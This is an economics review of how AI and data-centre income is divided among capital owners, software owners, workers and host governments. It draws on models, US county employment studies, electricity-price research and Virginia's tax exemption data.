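Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, use a simpler method. They write down how residents of a country earn their income and work out which parts grow as AI improves. With slightly simplified symbols, their equation is:

Residents' income = (1 − tK)(1 − fK) × rK + (1 − tH) × wH + (1 − tA)(1 − fA) × pA + T

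| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| rK | Total earnings of physical capital, including buildings, equipment, computers and robots |
| wH | Total wages for human cognitive work |
| pA | Total earnings of AI software |
| fK and fA | The fractions of the capital and of the AI software that foreigners own |
| tK, tH and tA | Tax rates on capital income, wages and AI income |
| T | Payments from the government to residents |

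Each term is one kind of income minus the part that belongs to foreigners, then minus tax. Wages have no foreign share because residents do the work.

The following example uses invented numbers. A country produces 100, of which capital earns 35, workers 60 and AI software 5. Foreigners own 60% of the capital and 90% of the software, and there are no taxes or transfers. Residents therefore receive 14 from capital, 60 in wages and 0.5 from software, or 74.5 in total. Automation then doubles output to 200 and cuts wages to 20. The other 180 goes to the owners of capital and software. The next table shows residents' income under two ways of dividing that 180 between capital and software.

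| What residents own | Capital earns 160, software earns 20 | Capital earns 80, software earns 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of capital, 10% of software | 86 | 62 |
| 80% of capital, 10% of software | 150 | 94 |
| 40% of capital, 50% of software | 94 | 102 |

If ownership doesn't change, output doubles but residents' income either rises only to 86 or falls to 62. Residents gain most from owning more of whichever asset, capital or software, earns most of the income. The table leaves out the price of the extra shares, which could offset much of the gain.

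Taxes can also give residents some of the income from foreign-owned capital. Suppose capital earns 160 and the government taxes this income at 20%, including the foreign owners' share, and pays all the proceeds to residents. Foreigners pay 19.2 of the 32 collected, so residents' income rises from 86 to 105.2. Growiec and colleagues warn that capital can move abroad to avoid such a tax, and that without international cooperation multinational companies would probably shift profits to tax havens.

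The equation includes foreign ownership but not location, and it groups computers with factories and office buildings. Wossnig's simulation includes server location but not ownership. Neither model compares a locally owned data centre with a foreign-owned one in the same place.

### Why income might flow to computers and robots

Growiec and colleagues focus mainly on transformative AI, which would let machines do every economically valuable task better than people and without their help. Until such AI exists, they expect human work to remain valuable. If people must still do some essential tasks, better AI increases demand for those tasks, and AI software's share of income eventually shrinks towards zero.

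Once AI can do everything, human work no longer limits production. Physical capital and thinking are complements, meaning that each is of limited use without the other. Developers can copy the AI software that does the thinking onto any suitable computer almost instantly, but somebody has to manufacture each new computer and robot. Buyers then compete for the machines, whose owners collect most of the income.

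A simple case of their formula shows how strong this effect can be. Let output be

Y = 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/S)

where K is physical capital and S is all the thinking done by people and AI. When both equal 1, output is 1 and each earns half of it. If AI raises S to 9 while K stays at 1, output rises only to 1.8. Capital now earns 90% of the total, or 1.62. The owners of all that extra thinking earn 0.18, down from 0.5, although they supply nine times as much.

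For capital's share to approach 100%, cognitive input (S) has to keep growing faster than capital (K). But Growiec and colleagues also assume in their baseline that the two grow at the same rate in the long run, which would keep capital's share constant under their own formula. Their prediction therefore requires computer and robot production to lag permanently behind improvements in AI, and they don't estimate how long it would.

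They also expect the change to be uneven. AI software's share of income may rise sharply at first, while there are plenty of machines to run it on, and only later fall as hardware's share grows. They think developers are charging low prices for now to grow quickly.

### Which asset stays scarce

Both economic models rest on the idea that an asset loses its rent when others can easily reproduce it, but they differ over which asset that is. Wossnig assumes that investors can always add servers, and that competitors can't match the leading AI model because its owner keeps it secret and sells access. Growiec and colleagues stress that software, unlike machines, is easy to copy.

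Much of the answer in both cases comes from the assumptions. Wossnig assumes that the model's owner earns a fixed fee and that investment pushes the return on servers down to zero, which rules out a permanent shortage of chips. Growiec and colleagues leave monopoly power unspecified and assume that each input earns roughly what it contributes, which rules out a software company that keeps charging far more than its software contributes.

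The models also differ on the order of events. In Wossnig's simulation, hardware earns high returns during the transition, and the AI model earns the rent afterwards. In the full automation scenario that Growiec and colleagues describe, AI software may earn a great deal at first, but hardware later earns nearly everything. High profits for chip owners in the next few years would fit Wossnig's prediction about the transition better, but would not show which model is right about the long run.

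Growiec and colleagues rank a tax on AI software, such as a charge on each unit of text a model produces, as the least effective policy in the long run. They prefer to tax capital, including compute, or to spread its ownership. Wossnig ranks an AI revenue levy above a tax on machines. The two positions differ less in practice than in their rankings, because Wossnig's levy also covers the value that compute adds. If the income moved from AI developers to server owners, a tax on customers' whole AI bills would still collect some of it.

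Evidence of several kinds would help decide between the two:

- **AI developers' profits after paying for compute.** If the model is the scarce asset, these profits should become large and stay large. Losses today could mean that hardware suppliers take most of the money, or that developers are holding prices down to win customers.
- **The hire price of chips.** If hardware is scarce, chips should keep earning more than their full cost even as factories expand. If anyone can add more, the price should fall towards cost.
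- **The lead of closed models over free ones.** A developer can charge a high fee only for something customers can't get almost as well elsewhere.
- **The purchase price of new chips.** If manufacturers raise it whenever hire prices rise, the rent goes to them and not to the companies that run the servers.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, matching a two-year-old model takes an eighth of the original computing, before counting better chips. Rent on any one closed model should therefore be short-lived. Developers could still keep earning rent by staying ahead, and the cost of doing so keeps most rivals out. The same paper cites projections of $1 billion to $3 billion for training a single leading model in late 2027.

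The purchase price of chips matters most for a country that hopes to own servers. According to Trends Group's *The Compute Hierarchy*, the American company Nvidia has an estimated 88% of the world market for graphics processors used in AI, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes more than 90% of the most advanced chips. Companies with such large market shares can set prices that capture most of the profit buyers expect to make. So even if Growiec and colleagues are right that hardware earns the rent, a Finnish or Malaysian server owner might earn only a normal return. Local owners would gain if they bought chips before a shortage drove up the price, or if they had powered buildings that others could not get. Neither model treats these cases separately.

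For a country with no AI developer or chip maker, buying servers is a speculative way to share in AI income. A tax on what residents pay for AI depends less on correctly guessing which asset will be scarce. Its main weakness is that companies can book the revenue in another country.

### Developing countries and cheap electricity

Well before the present boom in data centre building, economists worried about who would gain from AI. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, argue that AI threatens the cheap labour and natural resources that many developing countries export. If machines reduce the need for both, these countries' exports fetch lower prices and pay for fewer imports. This worsening of the terms of trade can leave a whole country poorer even while world output grows.

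Within one country, a government can tax the winners and compensate the losers. Korinek and Stiglitz think such taxes might do little economic harm, because many of the winners did nothing to earn their gains. But digital technology tends to produce a few dominant companies in a few powerful countries. If the winners are in California and the losers are call centre workers in Manila, no institution could make that transfer, and governments mostly look after their own citizens.

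Selling computing power might let a poor country with cheap electricity share in the gains. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin 2026), a World Bank working paper, examines this with a trade model of 85 countries. Each country's cost of producing an hour of computing depends on electricity, hardware and the building, and each country can produce only a limited amount. Buyers look for the lowest delivered price, which is the production cost plus a charge for delay when users are far away and a premium for buying from a government that the customer's country does not trust. The delay charge applies to inference but not to training.

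Production costs differ by only 12% to 20% across countries. In the model, hardware makes up about 90% of the cost of an hour of computing, and its price is much the same everywhere. A typical host that provided free electricity and a free building would cut that cost by only about a tenth.

A host country can charge no more than its cost advantage over its closest rival, so cheap electricity alone gives it little bargaining power. Lokshin's figures imply that electricity costs differ by only about 7 cents per chip-hour among the twenty cheapest producers. Armenia is getting 50,000 AI chips in a $4 billion project. A project of that size would provide about 307 million chip-hours a year if its chips were used 70% of the time. Even if the host had the full 7-cent advantage and could charge for all of it, it would collect only about $21 million a year, or half a percent of the investment.

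Financing costs can easily outweigh that advantage. Lokshin calculates that if an operator in a developing country relies on local finance and pays ten percentage points more for capital than a large Western cloud company, it has extra costs of 29 cents per chip-hour. For the same 50,000 chips, that would be almost $90 million a year. Local ownership could therefore make a centre in a poor country less competitive than it would be under a foreign owner. Some of the extra cost is income for local lenders and shareholders, but the centre still has to find customers at the higher price.

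Actual investment does not follow the cost ranking. Kyrgyzstan is the cheapest potential producer in the model, but it has 5 megawatts of data centre capacity and almost no foreign investment in the industry. Malaysia, India and Brazil, which receive the most investment among developing countries, rank in the middle. When Lokshin adds the premium for distrust, nearly all developing countries' potential exports to rich countries disappear. He concludes that enforceable data laws, stable regulation, reliable power contracts and good relations with the buyers' governments matter more than the price of electricity.

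The best-supported finding is that production costs differ only slightly, because this follows from the price of hardware. Trust is harder to measure. The data notes in Lokshin's *Reproducibility package for Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (2026) include an index of grid reliability based partly on scores he himself assigned, so a host's exact place in the ranking is only approximate.

A host country can gain more bargaining power from speed than from cheap electricity. In the Carnegie model, India would rise from fifth to second among ten countries if its projects took a year less and its electricity price stayed the same. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that governments ask for tax commitments or grid investment in return for faster approval. This approach helps countries with a capable administration and spare grid capacity, which many countries with cheap power lack.

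A country with neither can still tax AI services that its residents buy. In 2021 Korinek and Stiglitz proposed global tax rules that would let governments tax digital transactions within their borders. Their proposal and Wossnig's levy both depend on customers in the country, and a poor country may have few who spend much on AI. If foreign companies replace its call centre workers with AI, they pay for the service in their own countries, so the country that lost the jobs has no sale to tax.

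## Statistical studies of American counties: jobs, wages and prices

Neither economic model includes towns, builders or electricity bills. The best evidence on those comes from the United States, which has detailed employment records for about 3,000 counties. Economists have used these records to estimate how a data centre's opening affects a county. Their estimates range from no additional jobs to a rise of about 5% in private employment. Much of the disagreement comes from how they choose which counties to compare.

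### Why simple comparisons overstate the gain

Companies tend to build data centres in places that are already doing well. A large centre needs a high-voltage connection, fibre-optic cable, suitable land and sometimes a lot of water. According to Rice Business' *What really drives data center location decisions*, cloud centres cluster around network backbones and affordable electricity rather than skilled workers. Good power and network connections attract other growing businesses too.

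Bahar and Wright (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets*, found that between 2003 and 2007 private employment grew by 13.6% in counties that later received a large data centre and by 7.8% in the others. A standard regression that ignores this difference estimates that the centres raised private employment by 15%. When Bahar and Wright matched counties on their earlier growth, the estimate fell to between 4% and 5%.

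Many job figures in public debate come from input-output models. According to *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026), these models convert a project's spending into jobs at a fixed rate per dollar, then add jobs at suppliers and jobs that depend on the workers' household spending. Hicks, in *Data Centers and Local Job Creation*, objects that the result is a gross count, which includes people who leave other local jobs for the data centre.

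### Built centres against cancelled ones

Bahar and Wright have changed their estimate considerably. In their May 2026 paper, they used synthetic controls. They compared each county that had a new data centre with a weighted average of other counties (perhaps 50% of one, 30% of another and 20% of a third), chosen so that its employment had followed the same path as the county's beforehand. Any gap in employment that appeared afterwards was their estimate of the centre's effect.

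This method can't separate the effect of a data centre from the effects of other changes at about the same time. If a new substation attracts both a data centre and a factory to a county, the factory's jobs look like an effect of the data centre.

*New evidence on data center employment effects* (Bahar and Wright, 2026), a revision that Brookings published in August, uses a better comparison. It compares places where companies built data centres with places where companies announced projects and then cancelled them, using 52 cancelled projects. Both groups had attracted a developer, so they should have had similar power, land and growth prospects.

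| | May version | August version |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres in the sample | About 770 | About 1,500 |
| Compared with | Similar counties without a large centre | Places with cancelled projects |
| Total private employment | +4% to 5% | No estimate |
| Employment in related industries | Information sector +22% | Data processing +56%, telecommunications +43% |
| Wages | +3% | No change |
| House prices | +2%, not statistically significant | +2% to 5% |
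| Added jobs in a typical county | About 4,400, including 500 in information | About 100 to 200 |

The August percentages are averages over the first decade of operation. They look large because few people in a typical county work in data processing. The two job totals in the last row are not quite comparable because the August figure comes from the estimates for individual industries, while the 4,400 covers every private employer. But Bahar and Wright no longer give an estimate for all employers, and the wage gain no longer appears in their results.

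The May paper already contained warning signs. It estimated that total employment rose by 1.7%, or about 13,000 jobs in a zone of average size for the sample, across commuting zones, which are groups of counties that share a labour market. A hyperscale centre employs 50 to 200 people on site, so it is hard to see how a few centres could create that many jobs. Bahar and Wright also used high-voltage substations to predict where data centres would go, and found that the prediction was associated with growth in manufacturing and finance. There is no obvious reason why data centres would expand either industry, so places suited to them were probably growing anyway.

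The cancelled projects are a better comparison group but a small one, and companies don't cancel at random. If a project failed because the local grid was full, other employers may have stayed away too, and the comparison would overstate the benefits of the built centres. If prosperous residents blocked the project, the comparison would understate them.

### Fibre routes and growth abroad

Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, try to get around the problem with instruments. An instrument is something that makes data centres more likely to grow in a county but has no other effect on the county's economy. In their May version they used two:

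- how close a county is to a junction in the long-distance fibre network, multiplied by the growth of data centre revenue in China;
- the county's share of the country's urban college-educated population in 1980, multiplied by the growth of data centre revenue in the rest of the world outside the United States.

Chinese demand for data centres follows the worldwide boom in the industry but is unrelated to whether a particular county in Iowa is prospering. If counties near fibre junctions prosper more than others as that boom proceeds, data centres are a likely reason.

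The next table gives the May estimates for 1995 to 2020. Each is the effect of multiplying a county's cumulative data centre revenue by about 2.7 (one log unit). The last column adds state fixed effects, so it compares counties only with others in the same state, and differences in state tax law or electricity regulation can't explain the result.

| Outcome | All counties | Within the same state |
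|---|---|---|
| Total employment | +3.9% | +2.6%, not significant |
| Data-processing employment | +29% | +25% |
| Construction employment | +7.1% | +0.3%, not significant |
| Business establishments | +6.2% | +6.3% |
| Number of tax returns | +5.9% | +4.2% |
| Total wages on tax returns | +5.9% | +5.6% |
| Total income on tax returns | +8.2% | +6.7% |
| House price index, relative to 1995 | +18 points | +14 points |
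| Electricity price | +0.9% | +0.1%, not significant |

The effects on data-processing jobs, establishments, incomes and house prices persist in the stricter comparison. The estimated effect on total employment shrinks by a third and becomes too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and the construction and electricity effects almost disappear.

The wage row shows total county wages, not pay per worker. In the first column, total wages and the number of tax returns both rise by 5.9%, so wages per return don't change. Within states, wages per return rise by only about 1%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from an increase in the number of earners, which is consistent with Bahar and Wright's August finding that pay did not rise.

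The college measure is a weak point because counties with many urban graduates in 1980 have had other reasons to grow since then, such as the expansion of software and finance. The estimates depend mostly on this measure, since it predicts data centre growth much more precisely than distance to fibre does. Using the same instruments, Alvarez and colleagues estimate that having any data centre raises total employment by about 17.5%, which is more than the 15% from Bahar and Wright's naive regression. The samples and periods differ, but such a high figure suggests that the instruments have not removed all of the earlier growth.

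In a later version, Alvarez and colleagues replaced both instruments. They now combine the growth of large data centres outside the United States with the locations where terrain made long fibre routes cheap to build, often along railway lines, and where a data centre could connect to the cable. The new instrument is more credible because it does not systematically predict how counties fared before the data centre boom. Total employment, construction, payroll and incomes still rise, as do house prices and water use. They no longer mention data-processing jobs in their summary, although these were the most robust employment result in May.

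### Metropolitan counties, small towns and Texas

Yue and Zeng, in *Why better‑off cities and towns see more benefits from data centers*, study counties before and after they get their first data centre and compare them with similar counties that have none. Employment rose by about 0.9% in the first three years and by roughly 3.5% in the longer term. Wages rose by 1.1% and 5% over the same periods. Building permits rose by 16.1%, but household income rose by only 1.9%.

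Nearly all of this growth was in metropolitan counties, where employment rose by 4.1% and wages by 5.5%. The effects in other counties were negligible, although Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?* reports a small fall in unemployment there. Yue and Zeng attribute the difference to cities already having the contractors, equipment suppliers and engineers that a data centre needs. A rural data centre often employs fewer than 100 permanent staff and brings in many specialist services from outside the county.

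The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is mixed. In May, Bahar and Wright found larger employment gains in the smaller host counties (5.6%) than in the larger ones (3.3%). They divided counties by total employment rather than by metropolitan status, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

Alvarez and colleagues raise a more serious objection to Yue and Zeng's averages. A county's first data centre, they argue, arrives for reasons connected with the county's prospects, so its effect is hard to separate from the effect of those prospects. Bahar and Wright obtained similar estimates in May with a similar method, but their wage gain disappeared when they used cancelled projects as the comparison. Yue and Zeng's 5% is therefore probably too high.

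Hicks, an economist at Ball State University in Indiana, reaches the most pessimistic conclusion. He compared employment across Texas's 254 counties from 2000 to 2024, using the state's register of data centres that receive tax incentives. He estimates that each new centre adds 153 jobs in data processing and hosting, but the figure is so uncertain that he treats it as zero. He finds a very small fall in employment in the information sector as a whole.

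Hicks suspects that some of the apparent job growth elsewhere is relabelling. Since 2010, wired telecommunications has lost 294,000 jobs nationally and data processing has gained 256,000. Many of the jobs gained may be held by the same people at the same companies, whose work now falls under a different industry code.

Hicks's estimate of 153 jobs is not statistically significant, but this does not rule out a real effect, because he couldn't reliably detect one of 150 jobs with only one state's data. His estimate also lies within Bahar and Wright's range of 100 to 200, so the two results are more consistent than their headlines suggest. A data centre probably adds a modest number of specialist jobs, and there is no solid evidence that it adds thousands of others.

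### Builders and permanent staff

Building a data centre employs far more people than running it, but for less time. Meta's campus in Sarpy County, Nebraska, cost more than $2.5 billion. Construction employed over 1,300 workers at its peak, and the campus has created more than 300 operating jobs, according to a caption accompanying *Data Centers And Local Labor Markets*, a trade-magazine adaptation of Bahar and Wright's work. The investment comes to about $8 million per operating job.

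Hicks's only clearly positive result is about 195 additional jobs in commercial building for each new Texas data centre. A second method, which tracks employment quarter by quarter around the opening, did not confirm it. In the May estimates by Alvarez and colleagues, the effect on construction employment is about 60% up to 2005 and 47% up to 2010, but only 5% to 7% over the longer periods.

Building can go on for years if a company keeps expanding. In Bahar and Wright's May sample, 47 of the 93 host counties had two or more large centres, and construction employment was still 11% higher six years after the first one opened. Across whole commuting zones, though, the construction effect was close to zero. The effect may be too small to see in a larger area, or the builders may have come from jobs in neighbouring counties, which would be a gain for the host county but not for the country as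 a whole.

### Hyperscale against colocation

The May paper also compared hyperscale centres with colocation centres. Information employment rose by 43% in counties with only hyperscale centres and did not rise in counties with only colocation centres. The 43% amounts to only about 290 jobs, because hyperscale companies often build in small counties with few such jobs. But when Bahar and Wright paired counties of similar size, the gap between the two types of centre was still more than 30 percentage points. The number of information businesses also rose by 26% around hyperscale centres, which suggested the centres were attracting suppliers such as fibre contractors and network operators.

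A week later, Bahar and Wright (2026) revised that explanation in *What Industries Cluster Around Hyperscale Data Centers?* Telecommunications, the industry that should include many of those suppliers, grew by 46% in hyperscale counties and by 36% in colocation counties. Most of the gap came from a category that includes web publishing and search companies. After a hyperscale centre opened, job advertisements from other data-processing companies within five kilometres nearly tripled, though this result covers only 17 sites. Many of those companies were colocation landlords, who want to be close to the big cloud operators.

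The results changed again in the August revision. Data-processing employment now rises around both hyperscale and colocation centres, while telecommunications employment rises only around hyperscale centres. Hosting a hyperscale centre probably brings some advantage, since one appears in every version of the paper, but the explanation for it has changed each time. The advantage may also be weaker for recent projects. In one test limited to centres opened after 2016, the web publishing result reversed, although that test included only 11 hyperscale counties and four colocation counties.

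The comparison between hyperscale and colocation companies is the closest any of the county studies comes to testing ownership, but it is a weak test. A hyperscale company owns its machines and a colocation company does not, but the shareholders of both mostly live outside the county. The comparison could show whether it matters who operates the machines, but not what would happen if residents owned them.

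### House prices

Bahar and Wright, in their August results, and Alvarez and colleagues, in both versions of their paper, find that house prices rise. Bahar and Wright's estimate of 2% to 5% is more cautious, because the much larger May figures from Alvarez and colleagues may partly reflect the general growth of cities with many graduates.

Even a small percentage rise in house prices can be worth more than the new jobs pay in a year. In a hypothetical county with 20,000 homes worth $300,000 each, a rise of 2% to 5% adds between $120 million and $300 million to their value, while 150 jobs at $100,000 pay $15 million a year. Existing homeowners receive the increase only when they sell or borrow against the house, and later buyers pay for part of it. If rents follow prices and wages don't change, a tenant who doesn't work at the data centre is worse off. Housing is the clearest example in these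 studies of residents gaining from an asset they own, though that asset is local land rather than compute.

### Electricity prices

The studies disagree most about electricity prices. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, estimate that data centres have lowered them for households. Two of the three work at EPRI, a research institute funded largely by electricity companies.

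| Study | What it compares | Estimated effect on prices |
|---|---|---|
| Yue and Zeng | Counties with a localised utility, before and after a centre opens | About +5% |
| Alvarez and colleagues, May version | Counties, using fibre and college shares as instruments | +0.9% when revenue grows 2.7 times; almost nothing within states |
| Watten and colleagues | Household prices in states, using planned highways as an instrument | −3.5% when data centre capacity doubles |

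A data centre can raise or lower electricity prices, because customers' bills cover fixed costs as well as fuel. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $800 million a year for power stations and wires, and fuel costs of $40 per megawatt-hour. If it sells 10 million megawatt-hours a year, it must charge $120 for each. A data centre then buys another million. If the existing equipment can supply the extra power, the fixed costs are spread over more sales and the average price falls to about $113. If the utility has to spend an extra $150 million a year on new equipment, the price rises to about $126. In this example, the data centre lowers prices for other customers if the new equipment costs less than $80 million a year, or if the data centre pays for the equipment itself.

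Yue and Zeng looked only at places where the utility's territory was small enough to isolate the effect of a nearby data centre, and they warn that the 5% figure doesn't apply everywhere. A small utility may have little spare capacity and few customers to share the cost of expansion. Watten and colleagues looked at entire states, where a large grid can spread its fixed costs more widely. Prices could therefore have risen in some towns while the state average fell.

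Watten and colleagues' instrument is the length of interstate highway that the federal government planned in each state in 1947. Fibre cables tend to follow highways, and data centres follow fibre. They argue that, after allowing for population and GDP, the 1947 plan has no other connection with today's electricity prices. The estimate covers 2015 to 2024 and halves when they use only the years from 2019. The 3.5% figure is also a loose interpretation of their coefficient, which implies a fall of about 2.4% for an exact doubling.

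The evidence that prices fell is weaker than the evidence that they did not rise much on average. The highway plan used as the instrument never changes, so Watten and colleagues have to compare different states rather than follow each state over time. When they follow states over time without the instrument, the effect is close to zero. Their main estimate is also imprecise, with an uncertainty range from a 1.4% fall to a 12.1% fall.

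Past prices may be a poor guide to the next few years. Watten and colleagues warn that shortages of gas turbines and transformers could reverse the effect, as could building power stations for data centres that never open. The PJM grid region, which serves 65 million people in 13 states, already shows signs of strain. Bahar and Wright report that its power supply costs rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in one year, and that data centres accounted for nearly two-thirds of the increase. That share is about $8 billion, or roughly $125 per resident if customers pay all of it.

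### From a county to a country

A county that hosts a data centre rarely owns it. Profits from Meta's campus in Nebraska go to shareholders worldwide, as will those from Google's centres in Finland. American counties have thus hosted data centres without owning them many times, with small wage gains. Even 200 jobs at $100,000 each would pay $20 million a year, less than half the local wage bill assumed for the $10 billion campus in the earlier example.

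National gains could be even smaller, because some of the workers a county attracts would have had similar jobs elsewhere in the country. Yue and Zeng's results also suggest that a country with few specialist suppliers should not expect much extra business around the site.

Most of the evidence is from before the AI boom. The effect sizes from Alvarez and colleagues cover 1995 to 2020, and the employment records used by Hicks and by Bahar and Wright stop in 2024. Newer AI campuses can be much larger than the centres in these samples, which would mean more construction work and a heavier load on the grid. Nobody has measured whether their permanent workforce grows in proportion to their size. Individual deals also vary considerably. Hicks has since told Straight Arrow, in *What satellite images of the night sky say about the economic impact*, that a centre could leave residents significantly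 better off if it pays full property taxes, covers the cost of its own power and water infrastructure, and shields its neighbours from noise and emissions.

None of the four employment studies measures dividends from data centres. Alvarez and colleagues come closest by measuring total income on tax returns, which includes dividends and rises more than wages. But this total also includes business profits and gains from selling land, and it may have risen because wealthier people moved in. To measure the effect of local ownership, researchers would need to compare similar data centres whose profits go to different people, and there are few such cases in American counties.

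## Tax law and public accounts: what governments collect

For many places that host data centres, tax matters more than jobs. The News International's *AI data centre boom brings billions in tax revenue* (2026) puts property tax receipts from data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia, at $1.2 billion in fiscal year 2026, or roughly $2,700 per resident. But Virginia's sales tax exemption for data centre equipment cost an estimated $1.6 billion the year before, according to Bahar and Wright.

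### The taxes a centre can pay

| Tax | What it applies to | Common concession |
|---|---|---|
| Property tax | Land, buildings and, in some places, the machines | Lower rates for computers; temporary discounts |
| Sales tax or import duty | Purchases of equipment | Full exemption |
| Payroll and income tax | Staff wages | Seldom any |
| Corporate income tax | Profit reported in the host country | Tax holiday of ten years or more |
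| Electricity tax | Power consumed | Exemption or subsidised power |

Income tax on data centre wages raises little revenue. Data centre operators reported 9,395 jobs in fiscal 2025, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026). Average pay in the industry is about $100,000, according to *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), the state legislature's audit agency. A 5% income tax on those wages would raise about $47 million a year. The operators invested $48.6 billion in fiscal 2025, including $33.2 billion in equipment exempt from sales tax.

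### Loudoun County's receipts

Loudoun County taxes land and buildings at $0.805 per $100 of value and data centre equipment at $4.15, according to the Loudoun Coalition's *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026). Data centres account for 71% of the county's business property. Computers lose their taxable value quickly, but companies replace them about every five years with new ones that have a high taxable value.

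JLARC calculates that $150 million of computer equipment would bring a Virginia county between $0.4 million and $10.8 million in tax over five years, depending on local rates and depreciation rules. In proportion, the $7.5 billion of machines in the earlier campus example would bring in between $4 million and $108 million a year, compared with the $50 million in local taxes assumed in that example. A country that taxes only land and buildings would miss most of this money.

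Data centres supplied 31% of local tax revenue in Loudoun County, Virginia, in fiscal 2023. *Virginia pushes back on data centers* (Sowers, 2026) reports that the county expects $1.3 billion from them in 2026, equal to almost 39% of its budget. Loudoun and neighbouring Prince William County have used data centre revenue to lower real estate tax rates, and rural Mecklenburg County has used it to build schools. Data centres have few employees, so they add little to the cost of roads and schools.

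Loudoun is unusual, however. Prince William has the state's second-largest cluster but got only 7% of its revenue from data centres in 2023. Poorer counties in southwest Virginia often lack the high-voltage lines and large flat sites that developers want.

Heavy dependence on one industry is also risky. According to Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026*, Loudoun created a reserve in 2023 with a target of 10% of its annual data centre revenue, enough to cover a 10% fall for one year. If companies kept their chips for longer or moved them elsewhere, the loss could be larger and last longer.

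### What Virginia gives up

Since 2010 Virginia has let large data centres and their tenants buy servers, cooling equipment and generators without paying sales tax. To qualify, a centre must normally invest $150 million and create 50 well-paid jobs. The exemption also covers replacement machines and runs until 2035.

Operators reported saving $1.94 billion in fiscal 2025. This is higher than the $1.6 billion estimate partly because it includes local and regional sales taxes. The Virginia Department of Taxation did not check the operators' figures.

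In November 2026 JLARC published a new review of the exemption, covering fiscal 2021 to 2025. The exemption saved companies an average of $811.5 million a year over that period. The business it attracted generated $179.4 million a year in state taxes, or 22 cents for each dollar waived, according to Potomac Local News' *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1* (2026). The 2024 study had put the return at 48 cents.

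The estimated job gains have also fallen, from 84 jobs for each $1 million waived in the 2024 study to 29 in Scott (2026), in *JLARC*. A shift towards more expensive equipment doesn't obviously explain the fall, since equipment made up about 68% of investment in both fiscal 2021-23 and fiscal 2025.

Supporters cite a much higher return of 6.1 to 1, which measures workers' income for each dollar of tax waived. The state collects only a small part of that income in tax. Cardinal News' *A state study found that data center tax break was Virginia's 2nd* (2026) raises the question of whether it is wise to abandon an incentive with this return.

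The cost per job varies just as widely. At 29 jobs per $1 million, each job costs about $34,000, but this count includes jobs at suppliers and other businesses. Dividing the $1.94 billion that operators saved in fiscal 2025 by the 1,610 jobs they added gives $1.2 million per job.

JLARC's 22-cent figure excludes local taxes, which are the main benefit. The Department of Taxation expects the centres that used the exemption in fiscal 2024 and 2025 to generate $5.3 billion in state and local taxes over five-year periods, compared with $3.2 billion in waived sales tax. About two-thirds of the $5.3 billion would go to local governments. Much of the conflict in Virginia is therefore between the state, which bears most of the cost, and a few counties that receive most of the revenue.

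### Costs in other states

A tax exemption without a cap costs the state more as investment grows, even if legislators never approve the increase. When Texas created its exemption 13 years ago, lawmakers expected the state to lose at most $14 million in the next two-year budget. State projections now put the loss at more than $3 billion for 2028-29 (Gainey, 2026, *Texas lawmakers question whether multibillion-dollar data center tax break still benefits*).

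Good Jobs First, an American group that tracks business subsidies, has found that at least ten states each lose more than $100 million a year in revenue to tax incentives for data centres (cited in Hill 2026, *Welcome the Plants, Question the Abatements*, a draft paper for the American Institute for Economic Research). The count is probably incomplete, because 12 of the 32 states with such incentives did not publish even a total for the revenue they lost.

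Smaller programmes can also be expensive per job. In the Seattle area, an exemption saved companies $42.4 million between 2023 and 2026, and they reported adding 53 permanent jobs, which works out to $800,000 per job, according to the Washington State Legislature's *2026 tax preference review* (2026). The centres did pay more property tax after their owners refurbished them.

Bahar and Wright find that incentives equal about 2% of construction investment in counties with hyperscale centres and 62% in counties with colocation centres. They conclude that power, land and fibre determine where hyperscale centres go, and that subsidies may matter more for colocation centres, which bring fewer jobs.

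The 62% figure needs some caution. Virginia's sales tax is only about 6%, so waiving it can't save a company 62% of everything it spends. The figure is probably this high because the incentives cover the machines that colocation tenants buy, while the investment figure leaves them out.

### Would the companies have come anyway?

Supporters of exemptions argue that a state loses nothing by waiving a tax it would never have collected. If Virginia charged sales tax on servers and a neighbouring state didn't, a company would choose the neighbour over a similar site in Virginia, and Loudoun would lose the property tax too. Every state that borders Virginia has an exemption. JLARC also notes that the only major American markets without one, in California and northern New Jersey, are rather small for places so close to Silicon Valley and New York.

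Michel (2026), in *Not All Data Center Tax Breaks Are Subsidies*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a generally available sales tax exemption for business purchases is neutral taxation rather than a subsidy. Countries with a value-added tax already follow this principle by letting most businesses reclaim the tax on what they buy. Virginia's exemption is much narrower, so a small accounting firm in Richmond pays sales tax on its servers while Amazon does not.

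The practical argument depends on how much investment the exemption attracts. Let R be the tax that data centres pay now, C the sales tax the exemption spares them, and b the share of investment that would have gone elsewhere without the exemption. With the exemption, the government collects R. Without it, fewer centres would come, but those that did would pay the full tax, so the government would collect (1 − b) × (R + C). The exemption therefore raises revenue if b is greater than C / (R + C).

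The next table applies this formula to Virginia. It divides the waived tax between state and local governments in the same proportions as in fiscal 2023. The last row assumes that JLARC's latest review, like most of its earlier work, set b at 90%.

| Whose revenue | Source of the revenue estimate | Break-even value of b |
|---|---|---|
| Local governments | Department of Taxation | 19% |
| State and local together | Department of Taxation | 38% |
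| State alone | Department of Taxation | 58% |
| State alone | JLARC, November 2026 | About 80% |

If b is 90%, the exemption raises revenue in every row, including the one with a return of only 22 cents. The state would not have received most of the other 78 cents anyway. But JLARC acknowledges that nobody can determine the exemption's influence precisely, and its evidence includes interviews with companies that benefit from the exemption.

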